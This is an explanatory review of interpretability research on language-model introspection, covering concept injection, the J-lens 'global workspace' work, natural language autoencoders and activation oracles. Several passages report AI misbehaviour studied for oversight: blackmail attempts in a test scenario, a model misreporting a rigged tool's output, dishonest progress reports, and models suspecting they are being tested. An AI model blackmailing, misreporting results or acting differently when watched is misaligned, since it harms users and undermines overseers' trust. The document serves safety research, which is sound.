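An anomaly detector might respond to anything unusual, including an unusual prompt. Singh and colleagues tested this with a "gaslight" condition. Instead of injecting a concept, they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported this as an injected thought.

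The question had allowed only two answers, an injection or nothing, so the models had no way to say that the prompt was the cause. But when Singh and colleagues added that option, the models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Gemma 3 27B, in which Macar and colleagues traced their circuit, failed this version too. Similarly, when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues wrongly told Qwen that they had retrained its weights, it detected the injection about as well as when they described the method correctly.

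Some models also report changes to their activations that don't represent a concept. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) describes tests in which researchers set random parts of the activations to zero or added random numbers to them. Most models reported a change at least 95.9% of the time with the strongest added noise, while no model reported one more than 12.6% of the time when nothing had been changed.

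However, the detector measures more than the size of a change. Zou and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors didn't work in their task, and Claude Opus 4.1 detected random vectors in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength. Models seem more sensitive to changes along some directions than others.

In Gemma's circuit, the evidence features carry the information about the particular concept. The feature for geological terms represents geology, as it presumably would if the prompt were about rocks. It doesn't represent the fact that the model is thinking about geology. The gates come closer to representing something about the model, but "granite" and "bread" both lower them, so they don't specify which thought it is. At most, a low gate represents that something is out of place. Nothing in the circuit represents "I am having a thought about granite".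 The model can still report that thought, because "yes" comes from one route and "granite" comes largely from another.

Whether detecting an anomaly counts as introspection depends on the definition. Zou and colleagues argue that it does if the report meets Lindsey's conditions. Singh and colleagues set a stricter standard but accept that failing to identify the source of a change doesn't rule out self-monitoring, since a system could represent its own states without knowing where they came from. For Lindsey, representing one property of the state, such as being unusual in the context, can be enough. By that standard, the gates are a reasonable candidate for a very limited metarepresentation.

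### From injected states to ordinary ones

Injection experiments show that a model's report can depend on an internal state that the text doesn't reveal, but they provide much less evidence about how well models report their normal states. When Haiku works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, its Texas features fit the context, so an anomaly detector should not respond to them. A model could therefore detect every injection and still be unable to say that it had been thinking about Texas. Injections can also be far larger than anything in normal use. In their main experiment, Rubin and colleagues added a vector four times as long as a typical activation.

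Low detection rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Models never encounter injections during training, so they have no direct reason to learn to report them. As Lindsey points out, whatever mechanism they use must have developed for another purpose. It might have developed to track how surprising a text is, for example.

We learn more about ordinary states from the prefill experiment, because models disown words that someone else has put into their replies even without an injection. Lindsey used the injection only to find out what this behaviour depends on, and found that it depends partly on the model's own earlier activations. Researchers could study other reports the same way, by starting with something a model says about itself in normal use and changing the state that the statement is supposed to describe.

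## The part of a model's state that it can put into words

In an injection experiment, researchers plant a state in a model and see whether the model reports it. Anthropic's researchers have also worked in the opposite direction, starting from the words a model could say and looking for the activations that would lead it to say them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes this method, called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Most of the paper's experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method needs no injection, so researchers can apply it to the model's ordinary states.

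### From an activation to a list of words

If a researcher slightly changes one entry of an activation in the middle of the network, every entry of the final vector changes a little, both at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is a matrix that records how strongly each entry of the final vector responds to each entry of the earlier one. If h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the J-lens uses the average

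J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To read an activation h, the lens skips the remaining layers and applies this matrix followed by the usual output step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling step. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring ones. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this would be the logit lens. (For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers calculate the Jacobian to the second-last layer, because including the last one can make the readings noisier.)

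Averaging over prompts matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to name a concept with how that prompt uses it. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction makes "8" more likely. In most other texts, it mainly makes the word "spider" more likely later on. As a made-up example, suppose it raises the logit of "8" by 2, 0, 0 and 0 in four prompts, and the logit of "spider" by 0, 2, 1 and 1. The first prompt alone would suggest that the direction means "8", but the averages are 0.5 for "8" and 1 for "spider", so the lens labels it "spider". The lens identifies what the model could say because of this activation, which may differ from what it is about to say.

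The tuned lens tends to skip to the answer because it is trained to match the model's output. On a question that led to "red" by way of the planet Mars, the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the network. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

### A few directions at a time

The lens supplies one direction, or J-lens vector, for each token at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that can be produced by combining a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

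Suppose there were only two J-lens vectors, (1, 0) for "orange" and (0, 1) for "lemon", and a combination could use only one of them. The J-space would consist of two half-lines starting at the origin. The point in it closest to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is the activation's J-space component. The remainder, (0, 1), is not part of that component.

The limit of 25 comes from measurements in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5. Adding vectors to the combination improves the match more than adding random directions would, typically until the combination contains about 25 vectors. Even then, it explains at most 10% more of the variation in the activations than random directions do.

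### Swapping soccer for rugby

When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors in each activation, leaving everything perpendicular to both vectors unchanged, the model answered "Rugby" instead.

This result is partly circular. The lens finds directions that make the model more likely to say particular words, so swapping two of them should swap the words. A better test uses concept vectors made without the lens. The researchers built these from prompts such as "Tell me about soccer", much as in the injection experiments, and split each into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance.

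They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. Swapping the J-space components brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 88% for pure J-lens vectors. Swapping the remainders did so in only 5%, and even this effect depended on the J-space, since it fell to zero when they held the relevant J-space contents at their original values.

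Injections gave a similar result. When the researchers injected the J-lens vector for "lightning" while the model read a question about injected thoughts, the model named lightning only at the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought, so the vector doesn't simply make the model say the word as soon as it can. The J-space components of ordinary concept vectors worked nearly as well, while the rest of each vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

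### Thinking about oranges while copying a sentence

A model can also put concepts into its J-space when someone asks it to. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in many layers. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The model copied the sentence as usual, so nothing in the output revealed the other task.

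Words such as "thoughts", "imagery" and "focused" also appeared, often in earlier layers than the fruit or the number. They come closer than "orange" to representing what the model is doing, although they might just reflect the wording of the instruction.

The model's control is imperfect. A concept appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when it was told to focus on it, but more often than when the prompt never mentioned it. For concepts and sums, merely mentioning the target had almost as much effect as an instruction to focus, so much of the apparent concentration may be priming by the words in the prompt. Calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level for a mere mention, which is better evidence of control. Forbidding the model to think about the concept did not reduce its presence that far.

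In another test, the researchers told the model not to think about 40 concepts, including the Golden Gate Bridge. The concept nearly always appeared anyway. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of these trials and "damn" in 82%. The figures were 17% and 30% in the base model, before it was trained as an assistant. Neither appeared when the researchers told the model to think about the concept.

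Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model appraising its own thinking. If so, it would be a metarepresentation of an ordinary state, which the injection experiments could not provide. However, suppression almost always failed, so there were too few successes to compare with the failures. The model might represent failure whenever it gets an instruction like this, whatever happens in its activations. The researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the failure itself causes these words to appear.

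Instructions seem to have much less effect outside the J-space. When the researchers asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the lens. They also built a probe for Python code and removed its J-space component. Real Python code moved this probe a great deal, but the instruction barely moved it, so the instruction had activated the label with little effect on how the model represented the code.

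### Steps the model does not write down

The definition of the lens does not guarantee that the model uses these directions for anything except speech, so evidence about silent reasoning is more informative. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changes the answer to "6".

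In 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer 70% of the time. Swapping "spider" took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping "8". This is evidence against the possibility that the "spider" vector works only because it happens to contain a little of "8", since both swaps should then take effect at the same depth.

The researchers also built probes for the intermediate concepts without using the lens. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10–15% of a probe's variance. Swapping these components changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping the remainders. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space. The J-space component therefore had most of the effect on reasoning as well as on reports, although the part outside it had more influence here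 than in the sport experiment.

The model can use the same vector to answer different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed its answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across four kinds of concept, such swaps produced the correct answer for the new concept in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. At normal strength, they worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a way that doesn't match the J-lens vectors for those words.

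Gurnee and colleagues also tested the link between speech and reasoning by training Claude Haiku 4.5. They interrupted it during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. They then tested it without interruptions, on cases where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to write a progress report. Training the model's answers also changed its behaviour in these tests, lowering its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised its score to 0.22, but left the untrained model's score at 0.25.

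### What continues without the J-space

If the J-space contained everything the model knew about a text, swapping its contents would affect every task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

| Task | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
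| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether an inserted French sentence changes the language | Yes | Yes |

The lens showed "Spanish" during all these tasks, but the model didn't need it there to write Spanish or notice French. Seven other passages gave similar results.

Line breaking is an even clearer case. Sonnet 4.5, like Claude 3.5 Haiku, can break lines at about the right width. While it did so, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping character counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

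They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most severe version, accuracy fell almost to zero on questions with an unwritten intermediate step, but barely changed on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a passage. Accuracy on mathematics fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

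The researchers call the unaffected tasks "automatic", but say they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. In one surprising case, the model apparently needed the reportable representation to avoid a word, but not to say it. After the researchers removed the "France" vector from the early middle layers, the model could still name the country when given a sentence that implied France. But when asked to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe, it said "France" about five times as often as before.

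### How much like a global workspace?

The researchers compare the J-space with the global workspace, an idea about the human mind that Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly without awareness. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace, which broadcasts it to the other processes. "Consciously accessible" here means only available for reasoning, report and control.

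Parts of the comparison fit well. The J-space's contents are interpretable mainly between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. MLP blocks there amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. In some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026).

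Some attention heads specialise in copying J-space contents between positions. Disabling the top 1% of them cut reports of injected concepts from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, it changed the model's most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for disabling random heads.

The J-space has limited capacity, and 25 vectors do not mean 25 separate thoughts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at once across the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of animals, the J-space filled with animal words, including some that had not yet appeared in the list. The animal words largely disappeared as soon as the list switched to colours.

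Anthropic published three invited commentaries on the work as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. But they wanted to see evidence of "ignition", the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the human workspace.

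In later experiments, researchers blended the input vectors for two countries and gave the mixture to the model as a single word. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it jumped from one country to the other when the proportions crossed a threshold. This measurement doesn't use the lens, so it is some independent evidence that the network changes its behaviour at that depth. Dehaene and Naccache still consider it unclear whether the limits on capacity resemble those in people.

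The largest structural difference between the brain's workspace and a standard transformer is recurrence. The brain's workspace keeps information active through loops between regions, which a transformer's forward pass lacks. Successive layers can substitute for a limited number of loops, and written tokens can extend the process. But a person can keep thinking about something without putting it into words, and a transformer has no direct equivalent. However, attention can retrieve earlier activations directly, which reduces the need to keep a thought active.

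In the second commentary, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long separate three claims that are combined in the word "workspace". They find strong support for the weakest, that some representations are available for both report and flexible reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms for entering it and for affecting the rest of the network. The strongest is that this stream connects specialised modules, as the theory says it does in the brain.

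The evidence for a stream is suggestive but incomplete, partly because nobody knows how information enters the J-space. Butlin and colleagues also point out that the lens might be expected to find vectors with large effects inside the network. The vectors' wide influence could therefore partly result from how researchers selected them, even if each one works through its own mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of clearly separate modules. The theory led to productive experiments, but the results so far support the weakest claim much better than the full analogy.

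### Tests on other models

The third commentary is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. Nanda is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it, but he takes no strong position on whether this memory is a global workspace. He and two colleagues also tried the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using 25 prompts to calculate the Jacobians.

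Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the individual results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors shifted Qwen's reports weakly in the expected direction, and instructing it to hold something in mind worked moderately well. Tests with several languages and with misspelled words also worked. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is less capable than Claude.

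For questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors. The replication was weakest on reasoning tests like these, which provide the best evidence that the J-space does more than support speech.

The team's new finding was that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" tended to appear in the lens when Qwen processed puns, lines of poetry and other ambiguous text. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to recognise a pun. They may represent a decision to work out what kind of text the model is processing, or simply the fact that the text is unclear.

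*J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports that, on one measure, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 hardly changed this. GPT-2 is a small, old model that may have little silent reasoning to find, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space depends on a model's size. But the result is a reason not to assume that every language model has a J-space.

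### Words the lens cannot find

A J-lens vector stands for one token, but many concepts need several. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, the lens showed "black" rather than "blackmail". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a template lens, which averages activations from passages that lead up to a chosen word. With it, they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven and change a composer's nationality from Russian to German. However, the template lens has some of the tuned lens's tendency to skip intermediate steps and show the answer, and someone has to choose its vocabulary in advance.

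Like a list of active features, the readings don't show how the concepts fit together, and some make no sense to the researchers.

In roughly the first third of the network, the readings are mostly noise. The model may have nothing it could report at that stage, or the averaged Jacobian may be a poor guide to layers so far from the output. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* describes the R-lens, which changes how the Jacobians are calculated without changing the model's activations. The R-lens gives cleaner readings in early layers, so at least some of the noise seems to come from the method.

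In October 2026, Anthropic introduced the J++ lens, which combines this change with another improvement. The original lens weights every position in the text equally, although some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians. The J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster and learns how much weight to give it. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that produce bad readings. The lens also filters out words that appear for no good reason. It still uses one matrix per layer, and in Anthropic's preliminary tests it finds intermediate reasoning steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. However, each vector still stands for a single token.

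### Represented but not reportable

The model cannot report most of a concept's representation. The part it can report accounts for 6–7% of the variance, but this figure understates its size because variance depends on the square of length. A component with 6.5% of the variance has about a quarter of the vector's length. Variance also does not measure how much information a component contains or how much it matters.

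Some of the remainder might also be reportable in a form the lens misses. Butlin and colleagues suggest that the model's real workspace could contain a single representation for "sheepdog", or separate ones for a dog that does something and a dog that has something done to it. But for the simple concepts in the sport experiment, when the researchers held the J-space contents fixed, the remainder had no effect on the report. Much of what lies outside the J-space appears to be grammar and bookkeeping, such as whether a digit is the first in a page range.

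The model can often still report the information in these representations. While it breaks lines, the character count guides its behaviour from outside the J-space, but when someone asks for the count, a version of it appears inside. The report then describes a representation that the question helped to create, which may not be the one that was guiding the behaviour. The two match for the character count, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 did not match the method it used. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that the J-space may have a similar limit, although nobody has used the lens to test that case.

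The states a model can report don't have to be about the model itself. "Spider" in the J-space represents an animal, just as Haiku's Texas features represent a place. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the J-space holds representations of other representations or just more accessible representations of the world. When they removed the strongest J-space contents while Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness, its language became flat and mechanical. The same happened when it described a person waiting for bad news, so the effect was not specific to self-knowledge.

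The lens can help people monitor a model by revealing things that the model doesn't write. In the blackmail test, it showed "fake" and "fictional" before Sonnet 4.5 had produced a word. When the researchers removed the vectors for such words, attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 trials. Nanda notes that removing them also made the model less likely to write that it was in a test, which could itself have changed what it did next. An empty reading doesn't rule out bad behaviour, since a well-practised bad habit might run entirely outside the J-space, as line breaking does.

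## Translating activations into sentences

The sentences "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" describe opposite events, but they can activate the same features and produce the same words in the J-lens. The pair comes from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), which studies descriptions of activations in ordinary English. Such a description can state who lent the book to whom. It can also state an attitude, such as that the model suspects it is being tested, whereas a feature labelled "test" doesn't show whether the model suspects a test or is just writing about one.

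### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a way to get such descriptions without anyone labelling activations. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the target model whose activations the researchers want to read:

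1. The verbalizer receives one activation h in place of a word, inside a fixed prompt that asks for a description of the vector. It writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that produced h, reads the explanation and outputs a vector ĥ.
3. Training adjusts both models to make the error ‖h − ĥ‖² as small as possible, averaged over many activations.

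The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning, which makes explanations with a low error more likely, because it affects the error only through its choice of words. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error) / (average error when always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean activation gives an error of 0.5 and reconstructing activations from their explanations gives an error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

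This objective does not require readable English. Untrained copies of the target wrote nonsense, and some early runs degenerated into garbled text even as the score rose. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of a text. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to that style. To check whether the finished explanations carried information in a hidden code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the score fell only slightly.

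The explanations were also tested for information that the activation should hold, such as the topic of the text. Results on all five tests improved with training, though sometimes only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy at classifying texts rose from 83% to 86%. A model that had read the original text would probably do well on all five, so the tests are useful for comparing autoencoders but don't show that the explanations reveal anything hidden.

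### The rigged calculator

Anthropic's pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 includes a more informative case. A user asked the model to compute a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, which might look like a lie about the tool's output.

According to the explanations, the model had already worked out 491 and was returning to it. Words about deception appeared only at the token where the model misreported the result. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

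They then drew an attribution graph, which doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem. When the model wrote the answer, it attended more strongly to this early result than to the tool's output. The graph supports the claim about where 491 came from, but it doesn't test the claim about deception.

### Asking an activation a question

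An autoencoder describes whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what a researcher wants to know. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer particular questions about activations. In the version by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, the prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After an early layer, the researchers add the activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

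h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracles were trained on about a million questions with known answers. Some questions were about an instruction the target model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and some required the oracle to give the words just before or after the activation's position in the text.

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The word was not in the prompt, so the oracle could not have copied it from there.

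A question also gives the oracle something to guess from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about an answer on bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines the opposite fault, in which an oracle can't express a concept present in the activation.

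### Models that explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. They trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model:

- What kind of text activates this feature?
- If an activation from "Rome is the capital of" replaces one from "Paris is the capital of", does the output change, and to what?
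- If someone removes "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question, does the answer change, and to what?

The experiments tested whether a model learns to explain itself better than other models learn to explain it. For the question about features, the model being explained was Llama 3.1 8B. The table's middle column rates how closely descriptions of new features match reference descriptions. The last column rates descriptions of whole activations by how well they predict where in a text the model's state resembles the one described. Both scales go up to 100.

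| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

The target beat Qwen and the much larger 70B Llama, so capability alone doesn't explain the result. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier release, did as well as the target. The advantage apparently comes from having activations similar to the target's, as a closely related model does. The 70B model scored only 12.6 on whole activations until the researchers fitted a map from the target's activations to its own. Privileged access here is therefore shared by a family of models more than it is specific to one model. Song, Mahowald and Hu's earlier tests on grammar had also suggested this.

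For the other two questions, the target was Qwen3 8B. It predicted the effect of replacing an activation exactly right in 64.0% of cases, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.0% for Qwen without training. For the effect of removing a hint, the figures were 83.4%, 58.1% and 8.9%. Neither comparison included a near-twin. In the hint task, the explainer also receives the question and the hint, so a copy of Qwen might succeed by self-simulation, working out its answer with and without the hint. This doesn't require representing how the hint affects the answer.

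"Explaining itself" is also a loose description of the set-up, because a trained copy explains the fixed original. In the essay *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li, the lead researcher, writes that training the model itself can change how it behaves, so the explanations used as correct answers may no longer be true of it.

### Learning to report steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open models to report and name concept vectors added to their activations. The training examples also included random vectors, which the models had to reject, and prompts with no vector.

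Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate on 121 new concepts rose from 7.9% to 95.5%. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time and gave no false positives. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, reached 43.3%. The Claude models in Lindsey's experiment, which were not trained for the task, succeeded about 20% of the time, though the two tests differ in several ways.

The trained models had learned to recognise a certain kind of direction. The researchers also made concept vectors by other methods and scaled them to the same length as the usual ones. Detection rates were between 64% and 96% for vectors whose cosine similarity to the usual ones was about 0.7 or more, and at most 9% for those below 0.3. A general anomaly detector should have noticed many of the vectors below 0.3 too.

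The training made some models perform worse. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 51.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 82.8% to 13.0% on school mathematics. The trained models also became easier to steer. Steering with a vector for a wrong answer produced that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before training, partly because the original models often became incoherent under strong steering while the trained ones stayed fluent.

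### Fluent and false

Many claims in the explanations are false. The simplest check is to compare claims about the text with the text itself. Lek and colleagues did this for four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation was right that a real name was coming, but the names it contained were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell".

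Given the same explanations, another model picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The explanations are therefore informative but unreliable, and they are usually more accurate about the general theme than the details. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% about particular people or things and 24% about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims are more likely to be true if they recur in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens, and they trust those claims more.

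More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Their rate stayed roughly flat in Anthropic's runs and rose when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm from the text. The reward made such claims more accurate, but it worked only as a short final stage because longer use made the explanations vague. It also can't directly reward true claims about the model's thinking, because no judge can look them up.

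### What a good reconstruction leaves open

An explanation can be false even if another model can rebuild the activation from it. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by having Claude write false descriptions for the initial training. The resulting autoencoder reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for an ordinary one, but only 0.7% of its claims were plausible, compared with an already low 7.6%.

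Claude's false descriptions could preserve so much information because they nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on that part of a description. The falsehoods might also vary with the text in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn.

Training removed material that didn't help reconstruction. Zhang and Turner added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every initial description, and the verbalizer stopped writing it within 100 training steps. So the method is somewhat protected against irrelevant additions, but much less against false statements that carry information.

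*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that reconstruction scores alone can't show whether the text means the same thing to the reconstructor as it does to a person. If the verbalizer swapped the words "king" and "carpenter", and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading, every reconstruction score would stay the same, but the text would mislead a person reading it. Paraphrasing can expose a code that depends on exact words, but not necessarily one in which the reconstructor consistently takes one meaning for another.

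Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true statement. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations of equal length that point up, down, left and right. "It is horizontal" rules out two of them, but the average error of the best guess stays the same, because the reconstructor has to guess a single vector and left and right cancel out. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the copy lies between right and up, the statement becomes useful because it favors right. In three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in information and slowed the growth of false claims.

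Denamganaï also tested whether the explanations helped a language model rank a true account of a conversation above versions with one or two details changed. On a scale where 0% is the ranking model's performance with shuffled evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, it scored 12% with the explanations for Qwen2.5 7B, about 25% with those for Gemma 3 12B, and between 92% and 100% with the transcript. The explanations were much more useful for identifying which conversation an activation came from.

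### Whose knowledge is it?

A reader may recover the text from the activation and then work out the answer from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and lists it as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate. The basic check is to give a model the text without the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B, a trained reader and a model that saw only the text both averaged 64%. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68% and the reader 61%.

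They then trained a target on biographies of invented people with invented attributes. Readers that had not learned these facts never recovered any of them from the target's activations. When only the reader had learned about the people, it reported their attributes from its own knowledge, getting between 12% and 45% right depending on the attribute. Karvonen and colleagues' later oracles did recover some biographical facts that appeared only in the target's training data, so the limitation doesn't apply to every reader.

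In a stricter test, Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3 8B to judge an author's age, an author's native language, or when a book was written. With nearly every wording of the question, Qwen did better when given a verbalizer's explanations of its activations than when given the text itself. Explanations that only copied the text couldn't have produced this advantage. The result fits the view that Qwen represents more about an author than it can say when asked, though the verbalizer may instead have become better than Qwen at guessing such things.

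It is harder to tell from the text whether a hint caused the model's answer, since that depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on this question stopped improving early in training, and they suggest that the activations may contain little of the information. But a linear probe did find it in the activations of the two models Denamganaï studied. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and a reader could recover little about its effect from them, so the translation lost information in at least those two models.

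### Does the model believe it is in a test?

Claims about attitudes are the hardest to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to check one such claim, that Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested. They looked for signs of this suspicion in the explanations of 50 random tokens from each answer. The signs appeared in 4% of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced such a suspicion. The signs became more common when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was being tested, and tended to become less common when they made the prompts more realistic.

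Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference, but point out that it need not be a belief. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts would change in the same way.

The reconstructor also allows a causal test. In one experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation, which made odd answers much more common. Šekrst and Geld reply that this would also happen if the state represented the instructions or a disposition to give a certain answer. Identifying a belief would require wider tests, such as those Herrmann and Levinstein propose.

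### A new skill or an old representation?

A trained reader resembles a very flexible probe, so its success doesn't show that the model uses the information or represents it as a fact about itself. With autoencoders and oracles, a separate model reads the activations. *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't* describes injecting vectors that combined the J-space component of one concept, such as loneliness, with the remainder of another, such as justice. The model named only the concept in the J-space, while the autoencoder named both. A translation can therefore describe a state that the model cannot report.

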